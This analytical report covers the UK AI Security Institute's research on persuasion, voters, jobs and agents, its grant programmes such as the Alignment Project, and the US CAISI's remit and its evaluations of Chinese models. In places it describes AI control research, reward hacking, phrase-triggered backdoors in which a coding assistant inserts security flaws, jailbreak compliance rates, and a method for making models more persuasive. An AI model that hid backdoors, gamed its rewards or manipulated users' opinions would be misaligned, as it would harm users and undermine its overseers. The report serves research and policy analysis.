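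A risk qualifies if current or near-term frontier AI makes it possible, if it could cause serious harm, and if the team thinks it can track the harm and help to reduce it. None of these conditions mentions national security. The last one probably favours risks that leave data behind, such as payments and software downloads. The team started with four:

- **Critical overreliance:** operators of energy grids, supply chains or telecommunications depend so much on AI that its mistakes cause accidents or widespread failures.
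- **Emotional dependence:** people, especially the young and vulnerable, become attached to human-like systems that can manipulate them.
- **Fraud and crime:** criminals use AI to run more convincing scams on a larger scale.
- **Financial instability:** AI agents react to one another in financial markets and cause a crash or a shortage of cash.

It also planned to monitor AI's effects on information and jobs, and the use of AI in education, healthcare and justice. This work was not strictly separate from security work, even at the beginning, since AISI filed the criminal misuse team's first post under Societal Resilience.

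### The persuasion experiments

The Human Influence team's best-known study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, appeared in *Science* in December 2025. It tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, talked for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them on one of 707 issues, and then rated the statements again. The researchers compared the results with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

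A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved participants' opinions by about nine points, compared with 6.1 points for a 200-word message from the same model. A month later, 36 to 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

Larger models were more persuasive, but the training developers do after a model's main training run mattered more. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than an August 2024 version of the same size. The researchers' best estimate was that a model trained with 100 times the computing power of the leading models would gain only 3.2 points.

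The researchers also made models more persuasive. They trained a second model to predict how much each possible reply would change someone's mind, and used it to pick the best of at least 12 drafts at every turn. Hackenburg and colleagues reported in the July 2025 preprint that this raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about six points to nine, making it at least as persuasive as the August version of GPT-4o. This finding matters most for security because a propagandist could do the same without any AI company's permission.

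Adapting the arguments to the individual, which many people had feared most, added less than half a point on average. Telling a model to use facts and evidence made more difference, producing an effect of 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be persuasive. But the instruction to use facts also lowered the share of the newer GPT-4o's claims that were accurate from 78% to 62%. The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion, because a model told to make things up was no more persuasive than one told to use facts.

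The researchers estimated that someone combining the most effective methods could move opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who disagreed at the start. These are large effects, but the participants were paid to take part. The AI Security Institute's *How do AI models persuade?* acknowledged that people might not choose to have such long political conversations with AI outside an experiment. It also said there was little evidence of anyone using conversational AI for malicious persuasion on a large scale.

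Hackenburg and colleagues thought AI might become more persuasive than even elite human persuaders because it can produce so much information so quickly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) tested this by comparing AI with ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions. AI was more persuasive than the experts.

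### Chatbots and the 2024 election

The institute's study of voters was more reassuring. For *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,499 people in the four days after the July 2024 general election. About a third of chatbot users, or 13% of eligible voters, had used chatbots to look up politics or current affairs. When asked about their sources of political information over the previous four weeks, only 9% named chatbots and 54% named television, so the estimate depends on how the question is asked.

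The researchers then ran randomised trials with 2,858 people. In the first, participants rated true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. They researched two of the subjects with either a chatbot or a search engine, then rated the statements again. Belief in the true statements rose and belief in the false ones fell, and these changes were almost the same size for both tools. The chatbot users took about 18 minutes, compared with 20 for the search engine users.

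Luettgau and colleagues treat this as evidence that the two tools have the same effect, which is a little too strong. They had decided in advance to count any difference smaller than 0.05 as negligible. Their estimate was 0.02, but its uncertainty range ran from −0.09 to 0.13, so either tool could still have a small advantage, though a large harmful effect looks unlikely.

In a second trial, the researchers told GPT-4o either to be persuasive or to support whatever the user already believed. Neither version changed people's beliefs more than ordinary GPT-4o did. This seems to conflict with the *Science* study, where the choice of instruction made a clear difference. The most likely explanation is that the voters were researching factual claims and could steer the conversation, while participants in the *Science* study faced a model arguing for one side of a political issue.

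The AI Security Institute concluded in *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* that widespread concerns about chatbots and elections "may be somewhat exaggerated", but warned that it had studied only one country, one election and a few models.

### Jobs and AI agents

In February 2026 the AI Security Institute published *AI and the future of work*, which describes a pilot study of AI in the workplace. The researchers designed a realistic task for each of four activities common to many occupations. They recruited 500 people online and gave a randomly chosen group access to a leading language model from early 2025.

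People with AI scored 25% higher on average, but did not finish significantly faster. The results varied widely by task. AI improved the quality of monitoring and technical drafting by 22% and 23%, and cut the time people needed to interpret information for others by 42%. It made no measurable difference to planning and prioritising work, the most open-ended of the four tasks. The sample was small, and the institute called the results preliminary. The model was about a year old when the study came out, so the results are weak evidence about the AI that workers use now.

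In July 2025, AI's effect on jobs was only on the resilience team's watch list. The government then set up an AI and the Future of Work Unit, whose research arm is based at the institute. The pilot was one of the unit's first products. Ministers' interest probably made the subject a higher priority.

A month later the institute published *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study of what AI agents can do. It analysed 177,436 tools that developers had published between November 2024 and February 2026. The tools used the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting an agent to outside software such as a calendar, a web browser or a cryptocurrency wallet. A language model sorted the tools by whether they read data, analysed it or took action, such as sending an email. Human experts agreed with its choices 78% of the time.

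| Measure | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Action tools, share of downloads | 27% (November 2024) | 65% (February 2026) |
| General-purpose tools, such as browser control, share of downloads | 41% (November 2024) | 50% (February 2026) |
| Packages of tools that can make payments | 47 (January 2025) | 1,578 (February 2026) |
| New packages written with AI help | 6% (January 2025) | 62% (February 2026) |

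Software and other IT work accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of the downloads, so most agents were helping programmers. Few tools supported high-stakes work, with finance the main exception. Stein carried out the project with the Bank of England, as part of a trial of ways the financial authorities could spot risks from agents early.

Downloads are an imperfect measure of use. Stein could not see whether anyone ran a tool after downloading it, and had no data on the private tools that companies build. The method will also become less useful as general-purpose tools spread, because it is harder to infer what an agent is doing from a web browser than from a tool for transferring cryptocurrency.

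### Did the renaming cut this work?

The dates of the studies also count against Meyer's report that the institute had stopped watching for risks to society. Luettgau and colleagues surveyed voters seven months before the renaming, so their paper shows only that the institute was still willing to publish such work. The persuasion study is stronger evidence because its third experiment used a version of GPT-4o from late March 2025, after the renaming. The productivity pilot and the agent study also came later, and in May 2026 the AI Security Institute agreed to work with Microsoft on societal resilience.

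Perhaps the work survived because its leaders could present it as security work, and some evidence supports this. In one experiment by the AI Security Institute's Human Influence team, a detective chats with another player and tries to tell whether that player is lying about their gender. Either player can be an AI system. The institute justified the study partly by calling such deception "a critical link in the risk chain for loss of control". It also used a phrase from the renaming announcement, "risks with security implications", to describe its focus in a job advertisement, *Research Assistant Residency in Human Influence*. On its home page in October 2026, the institute described its evaluations as covering "national security and public safety" and did not mention society, although it featured the persuasion study.

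But a good deal of the research has little to do with security. In *Research Assistant*, a mid-2026 job advertisement, the AI Security Institute's Human Influence team described its job as identifying risks to "human agency and wellbeing". It had recently finished a large study of how people follow personal advice from chatbots, and another that tracked people over time as they formed relationships with human-like AI. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk about the team's work, Gausen reported that people came to want more AI companionship while enjoying it less, and that emotional conversations with AI brought them no lasting benefit. In April 2026 the team published a study of sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. Another example is the productivity pilot, which was about economics.

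Being labelled as security work therefore helped some projects survive, but not all of them needed it. The surviving subjects also all concern recent general-purpose AI, and the institute could measure them, either in large experiments or from data others had published. Several also had a customer in government or at the Bank of England. The US centre, by contrast, lists no programme on AI's effects on society in its remit.

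The work may have slowed since. The institute published no blog posts mainly about AI's effects on society between 9 June and late October 2026, though it wrote often about hacking and misbehaving agents. But the Human Influence team had also gone a whole year without a post before September 2025, so the gap doesn't show that the programme has ended.

### Subjects with no visible successor

Most of the social subjects that DSIT or the institute named in 2023 and 2024 reappear in later work:

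| Subject in 2023 or 2024 | Later work at the institute |
|---|---|
| Manipulation | Persuasion experiments |
| Misinformation and democracy | Voter study |
| Psychological harm | Studies of companionship |
| Quality of advice | Study of personal advice |
| What people use AI for | Voter and agent-tool studies |
| Criminal misuse | Separate team |
| Privacy | International tests of whether agents leak sensitive information, July 2025 |
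| Bias and discrimination | None published |

The institute has only loosely followed up its early work on privacy, and it has not followed up its work on bias. It has published no sequel to its 2023 test of the career advice a model gives to richer and poorer teenagers. Luettgau and colleagues asked about political bias, and 62% of the people who had used chatbots for political information thought they were neutral, but this measures users' impressions.

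The resilience team has also not published work on every topic on its own list. The institute has published work on fraud, emotional dependence and agents' payments, but no blog post mainly about operators of critical infrastructure relying too heavily on AI. It may be doing that research in private, since a public account of weak points in the energy grid would also help an attacker. The team had said it wanted to monitor education, healthcare and justice, but the institute has not yet published a separate study of any of them.

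## How do the UK grant programmes choose projects and extend the portfolio?

Since 2024 the UK institute has paid outside researchers through four programmes. The largest is the Alignment Project, which had £27 million for 60 projects by February 2026. The institute's staff choose the subjects for proposals and strongly influence who receives funding, so the grants are part of its research portfolio even though other people do the work.

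Grants pay for skills that the institute cannot hire. An economics professor is unlikely to join the civil service, but might spend a year on a problem that civil servants have described clearly. Outsiders are also freer to reach conclusions that a minister would dislike. Grants can also attract people to a subject that few have studied. AISI said in its first call for applications, *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants* (2024), that it wanted to "build a community of researchers".

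NIST gives the US centre six tasks, none of which is funding outside research. The centre has drawn on outsiders mainly through its consortium. This does not rule out smaller awards by the centre or grants from other parts of NIST.

| UK programme | Opened | Who could apply | Size of award | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | October 2024 | British organisations, with foreign partners | Up to £200,000 | 20 projects from more than 300 applications |
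| Bounty for evaluations | November 2024 | Individuals and organisations | Usually £3,000 to £15,000 | No announcement on the institute's blog |
| Challenge Fund | March 2025 | Universities and non-profits in Britain and abroad | £50,000 to £200,000 | No announcement on the institute's blog |
| Alignment Project | July 2025 | Universities, non-profits and companies worldwide | £50,000 to £1 million | 60 projects from more than 800 applications |

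### The systemic safety grants

Michelle Donelan announced up to £8.5 million for the first programme, on systemic AI safety, at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government announces £8.5m in grants for AI safety research*. Systemic safety concerns the wider effects of using AI across society, beyond what any single model can do. When applications opened that October, AISI wrote in *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* that it wanted to be ready for much wider use of AI within two to five years.

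Researchers in any field could apply if a British university, business, civil society group or part of government hosted them. They had about six weeks before applications closed on 26 November, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*.

The institute left most of the selection to two national funding bodies, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK. According to AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience*, more than 150 outside reviewers cut the applications to 82. A panel chaired by Siân John, chief technology officer of the security company NCC Group, then judged the merit and likely impact of each, and the institute chose the final 20.

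The UK government had planned to award the money in February 2025, according to its *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*. The institute named the winners on 3 April, seven weeks after Peter Kyle changed its name. The table sorts the winning projects using their titles and the themes the institute listed.

| Subject | Projects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Particular sectors, such as health, law, finance and transport | 7 | How to oversee language models in clinical care |
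| Workers and public bodies | 3 | What workplaces need in order to counter risks from AI |
| Security of AI systems and networks | 3 | Keeping data confidential while a model processes it |
| False information | 2 | AI disinformation and public disorder during security incidents |
| Privacy | 2 | Models that can work out where someone took a photo |
| Interactions between AI agents | 2 | How agents compete and cooperate in games |
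| AI decision-making | 1 | How AI should handle hard choices |

These grants funded work on subjects that the institute's own teams had barely studied, including healthcare, justice and privacy. No project has the word "bias" in its title. The institute also went ahead with two projects on false information, although Kyle had just ruled out a focus on freedom of speech.

If every winner received the maximum, the 20 grants cost £4 million, less than half of what Donelan had announced. The institute had a second phase in mind, since AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants FAQ* (2024) includes a question about "Phase 2 of the award". But by late October 2026, AISI had not announced a second phase on its *Blog* or posted there about what the first 20 projects had found, although they were meant to produce results within 12 months. The researchers may have published their findings themselves.

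### The bounty and the Challenge Fund

AISI used the bounty to buy finished tools for its own tests. It wanted new evaluations of how well models act on their own, such as whether a model could copy itself across the internet. It also wanted better scaffolding, the software and instructions that help a model use tools and recover from errors.

Applicants first submitted an evaluation design, which the institute's technical staff reviewed. Successful applicants received £2,000 for computing and built the evaluation to run in Inspect, the institute's testing software. The institute expected to pay £100 to £200 for each hour of development, but only if the result met its standards, so applicants risked doing much of the work unpaid. The institute still received so much interest that it extended the deadline by two weeks.

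The institute has not announced on its blog how many evaluations it bought, perhaps to keep the tests secret from developers. It also commissioned work without a competition in 2024, when it paid Epoch AI, a research group, to interview AI researchers about how soon AI might automate their jobs and how to test for that.

The Challenge Fund opened on 5 March 2025, three weeks after the institute changed its name. According to AISI's *Grants*, the institute wanted research on subjects including cyberattacks, misuse and stronger safeguards, but only work that would not happen without its funding. Foreign universities and non-profits could now apply without a British host.

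The institute's researchers took a larger part in this programme. Each shortlisted applicant could work with one of them, called a research sponsor, to improve the proposal. The institute also promised a quicker process, with two to four weeks for shortlisting, about two for revising the proposal and up to four for a decision. Applicants for the systemic grants had waited more than four months between the deadline and the public announcement.

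In the summer of 2025, AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) encouraged unsuccessful applicants to both earlier grant programmes to try the next one.

### Who pays for the Alignment Project

The institute launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million (about $20 million). In the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, Geoffrey Irving, then the institute's chief scientist, called alignment one of the most "under-resourced challenges of our time". The funding was large for the field. Transformer calculated that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of this research and Transformer's own main funder, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight in the previous year.

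New partners added £12 million in February 2026, as the institute reported in AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The partners contribute in different ways:

| Funder | What it supplies |
|---|---|
| UK institute | Public money, management of the programme and advice from its researchers |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute and CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation | C$165,000 for a year to each of four Canadian projects, with a possible second year |
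| Amazon Web Services | Up to £5 million in cloud computing credits |
| OpenAI | £5.6 million |
| Microsoft | Funding, with no separate figure announced |
| Renaissance Philanthropy | Help with administering OpenAI's grant |
| Two British public funders (the Advanced Research and Invention Agency and UK Research and Innovation), Anthropic, the Safe AI Fund, Schmidt Sciences and Halcyon Futures | Backers from the launch, with no separate figures announced |
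| Australia's AI Safety Institute, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and Sympatico Ventures | Backers from February 2026, with no separate figures announced |

The Canadian figures come from *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026). OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the £27 million. The UK institute's own share is unclear, so it is hard to say how much the British government is spending on outside alignment research.

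Private investors in the coalition can also fund companies. Universities and charities receive grants, but a company may have to give up shares in return for funding.

### What the institute asked for

AISI's *Our priority research areas* set two challenges. The first was to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they try to, which the institute calls control. The second was to design systems that don't attempt such actions. It described both in terms of "risks to our collective security", so the programme suited the institute's new name.

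The institute arranged its research questions by academic discipline, roughly from the most theoretical to the most experimental, so that newcomers could go straight to their own field. ResearchConnect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme to Tackle Risks* lists information theory and cryptography, computational complexity, cognitive science, and benchmark design among the areas. The areas also included economics and game theory, interpretability, and learning theory, which has its own list of problems in *Research Areas in Learning Theory (The Alignment Project by UK AISI)*.

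The questions were fairly specific. AISI's *Interpretability* asked whether researchers could tell from a model's internal workings when it was lying, and how they could know that the same technique would work on future models.

Another question concerned reward hacking, in which a model scores well in training without doing what its developers wanted. Developers usually fix the flaws they notice and continue training. AISI worried that this would leave harder-to-detect cheating in place, and asked whether theorists could model the process and predict whether models would learn increasingly complicated tricks.

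Applicants could propose other projects that addressed either challenge. The institute said it had no preference between theory and experiments, and accepted projects on governance or policy if they fitted its priorities.

### How the institute chose 60 projects

AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* sets out the process:

1. Applicants sent in a short proposal by 10 September 2025, with up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on what they would produce and 200 on the budget.
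2. Research sponsors judged each eligible proposal on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the strength of the team. A proposal had to pass on all five.
3. Shortlisted applicants had about four weeks to write a full application with a sponsor's help.
4. A panel that excluded the sponsors assessed the full applications, and a selection board made the final decisions.

The institute kept sponsors off the panel because they might favour projects they had helped to write. Each funder could also score the applications by its own criteria.

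The institute received more than 800 proposals for the Alignment Project from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, in eight countries. The overall success rate was about 7%, much the same as for the systemic grants, but about 60% of shortlisted applicants won funding, compared with about a quarter for the systemic grants. The first cut therefore mattered most in the Alignment Project. The sponsors were scheduled to make it in a week, based on a few pages per proposal.

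This gave the institute's researchers more influence over the choice of projects than they had with the systemic grants. They also had more relevant expertise than a general panel of reviewers, since few people outside the field could judge whether a theorem would help to align an AI system. But because they had written the research agenda, they might have been slow to recognise a good idea that didn't fit it.

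Independent researchers could apply, and the institute offered to find them a host organisation to manage the money. PhD students could not lead a project unless the host employed them. Grant recipients keep the intellectual property they create, but they must let the Alignment Project use it without charge and let others use it too.

The length of the grants may also have affected who applied. The institute recommended four to six months for projects it paid for directly, and six to 24 months for the programme as a whole. Several applicants asked how they could recruit in time. The institute replied that they could allow for recruitment in their plans and it would not reject a strong proposal for this reason alone. Six months is still very short for researchers new to alignment, whom the institute most wanted to attract.

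### What the winners are studying

The institute, CIFAR and Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* between them describe nine of the funded projects. The last column shows which area in the call each project matches most closely, judging by those descriptions.

| Lead researchers | Subject | Closest area in the call |
|---|---|---|
| Dirk Bergemann (Yale) and Stephen Morris (MIT) | Rules and incentives for AI systems, including what they should remember or forget | Economics |
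| Zhijing Jin (Toronto) | Guarantees about how groups of AI agents behave | Game theory |
| Ben Van Roy (Stanford) | A mathematical model of how training produces a dangerous system | Learning theory |
| Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli (Stanford) | A training method with more predictable results | Learning theory |
| Yonatan Kahn (Toronto) | Physics data for testing theories of how AI learns | Learning theory |
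| Linglong Kong (Alberta) | Whether further training can reliably correct misaligned behaviour | Learning theory |
| John Duchi (Stanford) | What data agents need in order to reflect people's honest preferences | Learning theory |
| Bei Jiang (Alberta) | Estimating how often a model fails in very rare ways | Evaluation |
| LawZero | An AI system that people can supervise more easily | Interpretability, in part |

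Most of the nine projects are mathematical, and several of the researchers come from fields such as physics, statistics and economics. The alignment team had hoped for this when it set out to divide the problem among specialists. Five of the projects are about learning and training, and none is mainly about cryptography, complexity theory or cognitive science. But nine projects are too few to show the balance of the whole programme, and the institute says that the 60 include cognitive scientists.

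Some failures are too rare for ordinary testing to reveal but could happen often once millions of people use a model. Jiang plans to estimate their frequency with statistical methods designed for rare events, which Brooks says are "currently underused" in tests of language models. The project is easy to connect to the institute's other work, because a developer would need such estimates for the safety case based on debate, which depends on the model's remaining errors being both rare and harmless.

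LawZero is taking a different approach with a new kind of system called "Scientist AI", in which one part proposes explanations and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as few goals of its own as possible, which should give it less reason to deceive anyone.

### The second round

In February 2026, ministers promised a second round of the Alignment Project that summer, in the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The institute later withdrew the promise. AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is "unlikely" in 2026, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

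The institute gave no reason there. It may have been short of staff, because several of its senior alignment researchers left in 2026 and the programme relies on such researchers to judge proposals and advise the winners. The government's reorganisation in July could also have delayed a funding decision.

By late October, the institute's blog had no results from the first 60 projects. This is unsurprising, since the institute announced the awards only in February, three months later than planned, and some projects could run for two years.

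### Resilience and alignment compared

The institute has raised far more for outside research on alignment than on society's resilience to AI. The £27 million for alignment is more than three times the sum Donelan announced for systemic safety, and almost seven times the most that the 20 systemic safety winners could have received in total. Alignment researchers could also request five times as much per project as systemic safety researchers.

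The sevenfold difference is a poor guide to how much ministers care about alignment. Donelan promised government money, whereas companies, charities and other governments supply much of the £27 million. The British government's own contribution to the Alignment Project could even be smaller than £8.5 million. The work also has different costs. Training experiments need a lot of computing power, while a study of how workers use AI mostly needs researchers' time.

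The institute also built up its own resilience team in 2025, which may have reduced the need for a second phase of systemic grants. Systemic safety and alignment also overlap. The Oxford project on hard choices, for example, won a systemic grant but would have fitted the Alignment Project just as well.

The sums are further evidence that the institute remained interested in loss of control after it dropped "safety" from its name. It started the Alignment Project, its largest grant programme, five months later. Kyle supported the launch and said alignment was "at the heart of the work".

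### Does company money shape the research?

The UK institute tests models made by OpenAI and Anthropic, and both companies now help fund its largest grant programme. They could use their money to steer outside researchers towards problems that suit them, or the institute might hesitate to criticise a company whose support it wants to keep. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) links the February donations to wider questions about digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it depends on.

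OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that the company's money has no influence on the selection process and pays for more of the projects that had already passed review. The dates support this, since applications closed in September 2025, five months before OpenAI joined. This timing argument doesn't apply to Anthropic and Amazon, which were involved from the beginning.

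The institute's safeguards deal mostly with its own staff. It considers conflicts of interest from the first review onwards and excludes sponsors from the final assessment. Funders can still influence which projects are chosen, because each may apply its own criteria. Publishing rules also depend on the funder, and the institute told applicants to check with theirs before releasing results. That could matter to a researcher who found something embarrassing about a funder's models.

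The advisory board is another possible source of conflicts of interest. AISI says the board guides the programme's research focus. Its members include Sydney Levine of Google DeepMind and Yoshua Bengio, who founded LawZero. There is no published evidence that Bengio had any part in choosing LawZero's project, and some overlap is hard to avoid in a field with so few senior people. But the decision would be easier to trust if the institute said which members had recused themselves from which decisions.

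Most of the nine projects are theoretical, and Irving has said that AI companies do hardly any theory, so the selection doesn't look like a company's attempt to get its own research done cheaply. OpenAI argues that outsiders should pursue ideas unlike its own, in case today's main methods stop working as AI improves.

Companies probably influence the balance between subjects more than the choice of projects. Four large technology companies joined the Alignment Project, while the government announced the systemic grants as its own spending. Better alignment would make the companies' products easier to sell, whereas a study of what happens when AI fails in a hospital or a chemical plant might lead to new rules for the companies. If the institute relies on partners to expand its grants, it will raise money more easily for alignment research than for studies of such failures.

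## What did the Trump administration remove from the US programme, and what did it add?

The Trump administration kept the US centre's main activity, testing advanced models for dangerous capabilities. It dropped the work on authenticating AI-generated content and told the centre to assess rival countries' AI systems, especially China's. These assessments became the most visible part of the centre's published research.

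### The staff cuts of early 2025

Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025 but did not close the US AI Safety Institute. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, left on 5 February, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025). The US delegation to the Paris AI summit the following week included nobody from the institute.

Later that month, NIST prepared to dismiss 497 people, and Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that this would gut the centre. The cuts targeted probationary employees, who are mostly in their first year or two in a federal job and are easier to dismiss than other civil servants. Nearly everyone at the centre was on probation, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the US AI Safety Institute* (2025).

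In early March NIST dismissed 73 people, none of them technical staff and 42 of them from its semiconductor offices (Axios, 2025). The Foundation for American Innovation wrote that the threat to the centre "did not come to fruition". The dismissal figures exclude people who resigned, however, so the centre may still have lost expertise. Howard Lutnick, the new Commerce Secretary, may have wanted to protect the centre, since he had praised NIST's AI work at his confirmation hearing (Fortune, 2025).

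### The agreement with outside researchers

In March 2025 NIST also rewrote its agreement with members of the centre's consortium. EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a reprint of a WIRED story, describes the changes. NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members, and asked them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". It dropped the task of developing tools to label synthetic content and trace its origin, and asked one working group to develop testing tools that would "expand America's global AI position".

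Stella Biderman, who runs EleutherAI, a non-profit working with the centre, said the changes came more or less straight from the White House. She was not surprised that the centre had to rewrite its plan to survive. Another researcher, who spoke anonymously, feared that discriminatory algorithms would now go unchecked. WIRED said it was unclear whether the new wording would much affect most researchers' work.

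Removing "fairness" probably changed little at the centre itself, which had already left bias out of its 2024 draft guidance on misuse. Content authentication was a bigger loss, because it had been part of the programme since Gina Raimondo announced the institute.

The consortium kept "safety" in its name for another 14 months. In May 2026 NIST renamed it the Artificial Intelligence Consortium and gave it six task groups on measurement and evaluation, with a focus on innovation and adoption, according to The National (2026).

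### Lutnick's six tasks

On 3 June 2025 Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The centre was never a regulator, so his complaint applies more to Biden's AI policy in general than to the centre's work.

The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) gave the centre six tasks. The table compares them with the 2024 programme, including the strategic vision published that May.

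| Work | Programme in 2024 | Remit of June 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance and standards | How to evaluate models and reduce their risks | How to measure and improve the security of AI, and help with voluntary standards | Narrowed |
| Agreements with companies | Voluntary, with developers | Voluntary, with developers and evaluators | Kept |
| Tests of advanced models | Misuse and, in Biden's order, escape from human control | "Demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons | Narrowed |
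| Work with security agencies | The TRAINS taskforce | Joint methods and tests with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies | Kept |
| Rival countries' AI | None | Its capabilities, its adoption, and the state of international competition | New |
| Hidden flaws and foreign influence | None | Backdoors and other covert behaviour in adversaries' systems | New |
| International cooperation on safety | A main goal | None | Dropped |
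| Foreign regulation | None | Opposition to "burdensome" rules for American technology, and US dominance of standards | New |
| Technical research | Research on AI safety in general | Research with industry on "harnessing and securing" commercial AI | Narrowed |
| AI-generated content | Ways to authenticate it | None | Dropped |

The effect of limiting tests to "demonstrable risks" depends on how the centre interprets the phrase. Lutnick gave his three subjects as examples, and the centre had already tested models' hacking and biology capabilities under Biden. Loss of control is harder to classify as a demonstrable risk, but the centre had published little on it before Trump took office, so there was little work to stop.

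A backdoor is a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input. For example, a coding assistant might insert a security flaw whenever it sees a certain phrase. Alignment researchers look for such behaviour in any model, whoever made it. Lutnick's introduction also mentioned threats in American systems, but the task itself names only adversaries' systems.

Opposing foreign regulation is an unusual task for a testing laboratory. Tech Policy Press interpreted it as a sign that the centre was no longer interested in collaborating with other countries, and thought it put the future of the international network of AI safety institutes in doubt. The network has survived, though it has dropped "safety" from its name, and NIST has since announced the network's list of key practices and open questions in measuring AI.

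### The AI Action Plan

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. The plan's text, archived as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), and a briefing for members of Congress, the House Science Committee's *Advancing America’s AI Action Plan* (2026), between them give the centre these jobs:

- test Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with Chinese Communist Party talking points, and publish the results "as appropriate"
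- lead tests of frontier models for national security risks, including nuclear, radiological and explosive weapons as well as chemical and biological ones
- help other federal agencies run their own evaluations, and hold meetings on the subject at least twice a year
- help gather intelligence on foreign AI projects
- help write security standards for data centres that handle sensitive government work
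- strengthen the government's ability to respond to AI incidents
- work with the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and the National Science Foundation on interpretability, control and resistance to attack.

The last of these brought back subjects close to alignment, seven weeks after Lutnick had left them out. The White House argued that developers often cannot explain why a model gives a particular answer, and that this makes AI hard to rely on in defence. The UK institute had made a similar move that spring when it described loss of control as a security risk. But DARPA was to lead the American programme, so the centre's share of the research may be small.

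In the same plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity from its framework for managing AI risks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation.

### The assessments of Chinese models

The centre published its assessment of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, on 30 September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. Some were public, and the centre had built others with universities and federal agencies. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives the main results:

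- The best American model solved over 20% more of the hacking and software tasks than the best DeepSeek model.
- When the testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives.

The American model GPT-5-mini also cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous.

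In December CAISI reported that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was only modestly better than DeepSeek's V3.1, and still behind older American models at hacking and software engineering. Its answers matched about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when it was questioned in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic, so a test in English alone would have missed most of the censorship.

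By May 2026 the centre was estimating how many months Chinese developers were behind. It adapted item response theory, a method for scoring exams, by treating models as students and tasks as questions. Each model *i* has a capability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model succeeds is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ). The function σ turns the difference into a probability, which is 50% when capability equals difficulty and approaches 100% as capability rises above difficulty. The centre estimated capabilities and difficulties from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, which allowed it to compare models that had not all been tested on the same benchmarks.

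By this measure, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models, roughly level with GPT-5. V4 Pro scored 800 points on the centre's scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than ten times as high. The cost finding from September had reversed, and V4 Pro was now cheaper than the closest American model, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks. The centre published this result even though it suited Lutnick's message less well than the earlier one.

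The July 2026 report on GLM-5.2, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), judged the model about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. The gap depended heavily on the kind of task:

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into attacks (ExploitBench) | 21% | 41% | 57% |
| Rewriting software in another programming language (PortBench) | 42% | 78% | 80% |
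| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91% | 96% | 93% |
| Advanced high school mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 99% | 100% | 100% |

GLM-5.2 nearly matched the American models at answering questions but fell well behind on long tasks. It refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused any of ten tasks that involved building an attack without a stated malicious purpose.

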